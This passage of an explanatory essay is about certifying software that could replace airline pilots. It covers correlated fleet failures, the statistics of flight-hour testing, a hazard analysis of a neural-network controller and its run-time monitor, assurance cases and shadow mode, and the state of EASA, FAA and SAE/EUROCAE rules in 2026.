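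Grounding the fleet after one aircraft fails does not help if the same trigger affects many aircraft at once, or affects others before they can be grounded. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Their laser sensors gave false readings in the rain, so the software treated the drones as landed and cut their motors in mid-air. In October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same crane in Arizona, one shortly after the other.

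Backup systems can share a flaw in the same way. In 2015, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power if its four generator control units ran continuously for 248 days. The number suggests a counter of hundredths of a second that overflows at 2³¹, since

2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.6 days

and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Four identical units that started together would fail together, however reliable each one was. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically.

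A larger case followed in late 2025, after a JetBlue A320 dropped its nose without a command, injuring several people before the pilots landed it. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a change of software or equipment. The case illustrates both sides of the argument, because one weakness affected thousands of aircraft, but airlines corrected most of them within days.

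Pilots are not fully independent of each other either. They train from the same manuals, and two of the three crews known to have faced the false MCAS activation lost their aircraft. But the third crew survived in an aircraft that crashed the next day with the same fault, killing everyone aboard. Software flying that aircraft on both days would probably have responded the same way each time.

Engineers can try to recover some of this diversity by having separate teams write different programs for the same task. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Using different programs may still help, but multiplying their failure rates can underestimate how often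 they will fail together.

Even with identical software, adaptive controllers would differ from aircraft to aircraft, because each one's gains depend on the gusts and commands it has encountered. They could still share a failure, since they would all use the same adaptation law. A steady wake like the one that made the controller on NASA's F/A-18 adapt incorrectly could do the same to any of them. The differences would also make the fault harder to reproduce, because an engineer testing one aircraft might find gains that worked well.

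## What would have to be shown before the role is handed over?

Measuring how often software meant to replace a pilot fails in the worst ways would take centuries of test flights, so regulators will have to rely largely on other evidence. They will also have to decide what standard that evidence must meet.

### Why flight hours are not enough

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need enough hours that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

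e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ

For the catastrophic limit of one failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. A single failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, write that testing might take hundreds of billions of hours, but the study they cite is about miles of driving.)

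The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which is doubtful for a system that adapts. Suppose an adaptive controller fails only when its gains are in a certain range, and fails once in a million hours there. During the test, the fleet spends one hour in 10,000 in that range. The overall rate is then one failure in 10 billion hours, and the fleet has about a 74% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. Later the airline moves the aircraft to rougher routes, where the gains spend one hour in 100 in the dangerous range. With the same software, the controller now fails once in 100 million hours, a rate ten times the limit.

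### Simulation and proof

The National Research Council suggested that computers could quickly run some autonomous systems through millions of simulated scenarios, which would give a statistical basis for judging their safety. Each run can also start at the moment of trouble. For example, software that takes over when a lone pilot collapses would have to save the aircraft in 999 of every 1,000 cases. If it does so in all of 3,000 simulated collapses, engineers can be 95% confident that it meets this requirement.

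Testing in a simulator works only if the simulated emergencies resemble the real ones and occur in realistic proportions. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alarms that confused the crews. Engineers also can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

The formal proof for a run-time monitor holds no matter what the main controller commands, but it assumes that the sensors are right, the model matches the aircraft and the limits are sensible. Engineers need a systematic way to find such assumptions.

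### A hazard analysis of a neural network and its monitor

One way to do this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Alves and colleagues applied to the landing gear. It starts with a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands or receives information. Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to plan a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation behind another.

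The network would learn by trial and error in simulation before the flight. A run-time monitor would change the network's commands when necessary to avoid a collision or keep the aircraft inside a geofence. A separate monitor would watch quantities such as speed, load and angle of attack, and return control to a safety pilot if any of them went out of range. Hobbs and colleagues count the safety pilot as a third run-time assurance system, and the only nondeterministic one.

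They began with five kinds of loss, from injury to a failed mission, and six hazards that could cause them, such as flying too close to another aircraft. Then they went through the signals between the parts. These are some of the unsafe actions they found:

| Part | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Commands a path that breaks a limit | Its training ignored the limits | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the monitor running |
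| Run-time monitor | Sends an unsafe command | It uses feet per second where the next unit expects knots | Match the units and data format |
| Run-time monitor | Corrects the path too late | The calculation takes too long | Finish within part of each computing cycle |
| Run-time monitor | Sends no correction | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| Sensors | Report a false position or speed | A sensor is faulty | The safety pilot checks the instruments and looks outside |
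| Safety pilot | Takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the other aircraft | End the test |
| Safety pilot | Takes over too early | Not knowing the monitors' limits | Explain the limits before every flight |

Several of these failures could happen even if the monitor's mathematics were perfect. The analysis also led Hobbs and colleagues to add signals showing the crew what the network and monitor were doing. They noticed that someone might set a new geofence when the aircraft was already too close to it to stop in time, so they required the cockpit interface to check for this before passing the new boundary to the monitor.

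The monitor did not cover some dangers. Flying briefly through the other aircraft's jet wash may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. The network's training would discourage this, but the monitor would not prevent it. Under the requirements, the safety pilot decides when to step in and must know that the monitor offers no protection here.

The published tables list 33 requirements for the signals from the network, the run-time monitor, the switch that selects who is flying, and the aircraft's sensors. By a simple count, 15 of them involve alerting the pilot or the test engineer, or relying on the pilot to check something or take over. The plan also assumes that the pilots or ground crew will notice any unforeseen conditions. This is reasonable for a test flight with a safety pilot, but removing the pilot would mean rewriting those 15 requirements.

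STPA does not produce a failure rate, and its list of unsafe actions is only as complete as the analysts make it. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early-stage work and do not specify how often the monitor may miss a danger or raise a false alarm.

### Removing the crew from old safety analyses

The same problem arises with airliners already in service, where some failures are classified on the assumption that the crew will deal with them. Without a crew, that classification may be wrong, even though the aircraft and its paperwork look the same.

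In the earlier example, the rules allow a malfunction once in 100,000 hours, even though it destroys the aircraft unless the crew corrects it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have 30 such malfunctions a year. With no crew and nothing else to correct them, the airline would lose 30 aircraft a year.

Alves and colleagues set out to identify the safety requirements that arise when a machine reduces or removes the human role, and how safety assurance would need to change as a result. In practice, engineers could go through every failure in the old analysis and assume that nobody responds. They would then reduce a failure's severity only if a specific automatic function could deal with it and there was separate evidence for that function.

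This would be a great deal of work, and a manufacturer could fairly object to redoing the parts of an analysis that never relied on the crew. But someone has to identify those parts, and the documents may not make them clear, as Boeing's scattered description of MCAS showed. For flights with one pilot awake, engineers would need to look for tasks that require two pilots or an immediate second opinion, which are less obvious.

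### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each of these to evidence. For example, the claim that an aircraft will not cross a geofence might depend on claims that its measured position is accurate, that the monitor acts in time, and that the backup turn works. Sensor tests, timing measurements and flight tests could support these. Alves and colleagues propose using this structure to combine simulation with model checking, a method in which a computer searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule. Hobbs and colleagues planned to use their STPA results in the same way.

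An assurance case shows reviewers where the argument depends on a pilot. It also helps them see how small doubts add up. If a claim depends on three others, and the evidence gives 95% confidence in each, the confidence that all three are true is about 86% if the doubts are independent. With 20 such claims, it falls to about 36%.

People who already believe a system is safe can write a persuasive safety case without looking hard for problems. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People arguing for removing pilots could make the same mistake if they relied on the good record of aircraft that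 had pilots aboard.

### Shadow mode and monitoring in service

In shadow mode, software receives live information and records what it would do, but cannot move the controls. For example, Hobbs and colleagues report that in the US Air Force's Have Raider tests, a collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions.

Airlines could use this method to collect evidence on how software handles real malfunctions. In the earlier illustration, a machine prepared for 99.99% of malfunctions could be much safer than present crews. Software would have to respond suitably to about 30,000 malfunctions in a row to show with 95% confidence that it had reached that level. Crews manage a malfunction on about one flight in five, so an airline with 1,000 flights a day would meet that many in five months. Experts would have to judge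 the cases where the software and the crew disagreed, because the crew would not always be right.

Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the software had been flying. If the software would have pulled up two seconds before the pilot did, the record shows the timing but not whether the recovery would have worked. This is a particular problem for adaptive controllers, because they learn from the effects of their own commands, and in shadow mode those commands are not carried out.

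Take the damaged aircraft from the first section, flying with a fixed gain of 2 while an adaptive controller learns in shadow mode. The pilot commands a steady roll of 10 degrees per second, and the aircraft rolls at 20. With γ = 0.02, the adaptation law raises the shadow gain by

k′ = 0.02 × (20 − 10) × 20 = 4 per second

and it keeps rising for as long as the roll lasts. If the adaptive controller were flying the aircraft, the rising gain would reduce the error, and the gain would settle at 3. Shadow mode would therefore make this controller look much worse than it is. It suits monitors, fault diagnosis and the choice of an airport better, since these do not depend on continuous feedback.

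Once the software is in control, flight records can show whether the assumptions behind its approval were right. Suppose engineers expected a monitor to intervene once every 10,000 flight hours. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a month should then see about ten interventions a month. If there are 25, something is almost certainly different from what they expected, and they can investigate before there is an accident. For adaptive controllers, the records should include the gains.

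In-service data arrive too late to justify the first flights with passengers. They also have limited value unless someone has the authority to act on them, as the delay in grounding the 737 MAX showed.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

European and American authorities are developing rules for artificial intelligence in aviation, but none has yet set out how a learning system could be approved to take over an airline pilot's role. Most of their work concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from data. A simple model reference adaptive controller learns in flight but has no training data, so these rules do not clearly cover it. It would still have to pass the existing certification process.

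In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of artificial intelligence. A Level 0 system processes information without a link to decisions. A Level 1 system helps a person understand a situation or decide what to do. A Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention. Software that limits other automation while a pilot supervises would fit Level 2, and replacing that pilot would require Level 3.

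EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, published in November 2025 as NPA 2025-07, cover Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September paper lists its recent work but does not mention one.

EASA's guidance on Level 3 is only a draft. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of its concept paper for comment. The draft covers operations in which the person responsible is remote or not present at all, and it adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Such software doesn't necessarily learn in flight, because engineers can train it in simulation and then freeze it, as they did with the network in Have Leash. EASA wrote its 2024 guidance for models that are frozen when it approves them.

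EASA writes that where people remain involved, "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong, and how that person will receive alerts, override the system and recover. The experiments on monitoring and surprise suggest that many proposed roles would fail this test.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and treats them as needing different kinds of assurance. It recommends introducing artificial intelligence gradually, starting where the risk is low, and treating it as a tool for which people remain responsible. Because the roadmap is a plan and not a rule, it neither approves learning in flight nor sets a general level of human oversight.

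The most detailed technical standard is a joint project of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Existing software standards expect engineers to trace the code back to what the system is supposed to do. With machine learning, much of the detailed design comes from data, so that link is missing. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, explains that the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that finish learning before use, so it excludes learning in flight.

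The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but human factors are outside its scope, so it gives no guidance on how much oversight a system needs. It also limits machine learning to development assurance level C, which corresponds to failures classed as major, so it would exclude a machine-learning system whose own failure could be catastrophic. A manufacturer might get around this limit by putting a verified monitor beside the learned software, because aviation guidance sometimes allows a lower assurance level for one part if an independent part protects against its errors. The manufacturer would still have to show that the monitor was independent and could prevent the failure.

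SAE and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, now gives a target of 31 December. The group also plans a report on human factors by that date and one on reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

### Safe compared with what?

Alves and colleagues want new systems to provide an "equivalent, or better" level of safety, and EASA expects its proposed AI rules to maintain the current level. This standard seems fair, because passengers should not face more danger so that an airline can employ fewer pilots. But nobody knows how many accidents pilots now prevent, so engineers cannot simply measure the pilot's contribution and require the machine to match it.

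Regulators could compare accident rates for complete flights instead. At the present rate of about 1.6 accidents per million flights, a new fleet would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. A thousand aircraft making four flights a day could do this in about 15 months. But a fleet as safe as today's would have three accidents on average in that time, and only a 5% chance of having none. A new fleet would have to be considerably safer to be likely to pass. It would also be flying for those 15 months without proof that it was safe, though cargo flights could provide some of the evidence without carrying passengers.

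A numerical target avoids the difficulty of measuring pilots. Engineers can divide it among the aircraft's parts and check each one, as they already do with the limit of one in a billion. But that limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure the manufacturer has identified. Software could meet it for every one of them and still be less safe than a crew if it handled other problems badly. The same limit could also be too strict for the pilot's whole job, because nobody has shown that pilots are that reliable.

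Some people would want the machine to be clearly safer than both the present crew and the numerical target. One good reason is that a flaw in shared software could affect every aircraft. A safety margin would also allow for accidents that crews have prevented but nobody has counted.

Requiring a large margin could delay a system that prevents accidents. The world's airlines had about 39 jet accidents a year between 2007 and 2016. If a system could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 19 more accidents than necessary. This is a strong argument against delay when a system's benefit is well established, but the benefit of replacing pilots is uncertain. Until there is better evidence, airlines could get some of the benefit by adding the software and keeping the pilots.

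A reasonable standard would combine the numerical limits for known failures with a comparison with today's two-pilot crews over the whole flight, including a margin for shared faults. Regulators should set that margin before they see the results. Otherwise a manufacturer could compare its software with a tired crew in one test and a lone pilot in another, and choose whichever comparison made the software look better.
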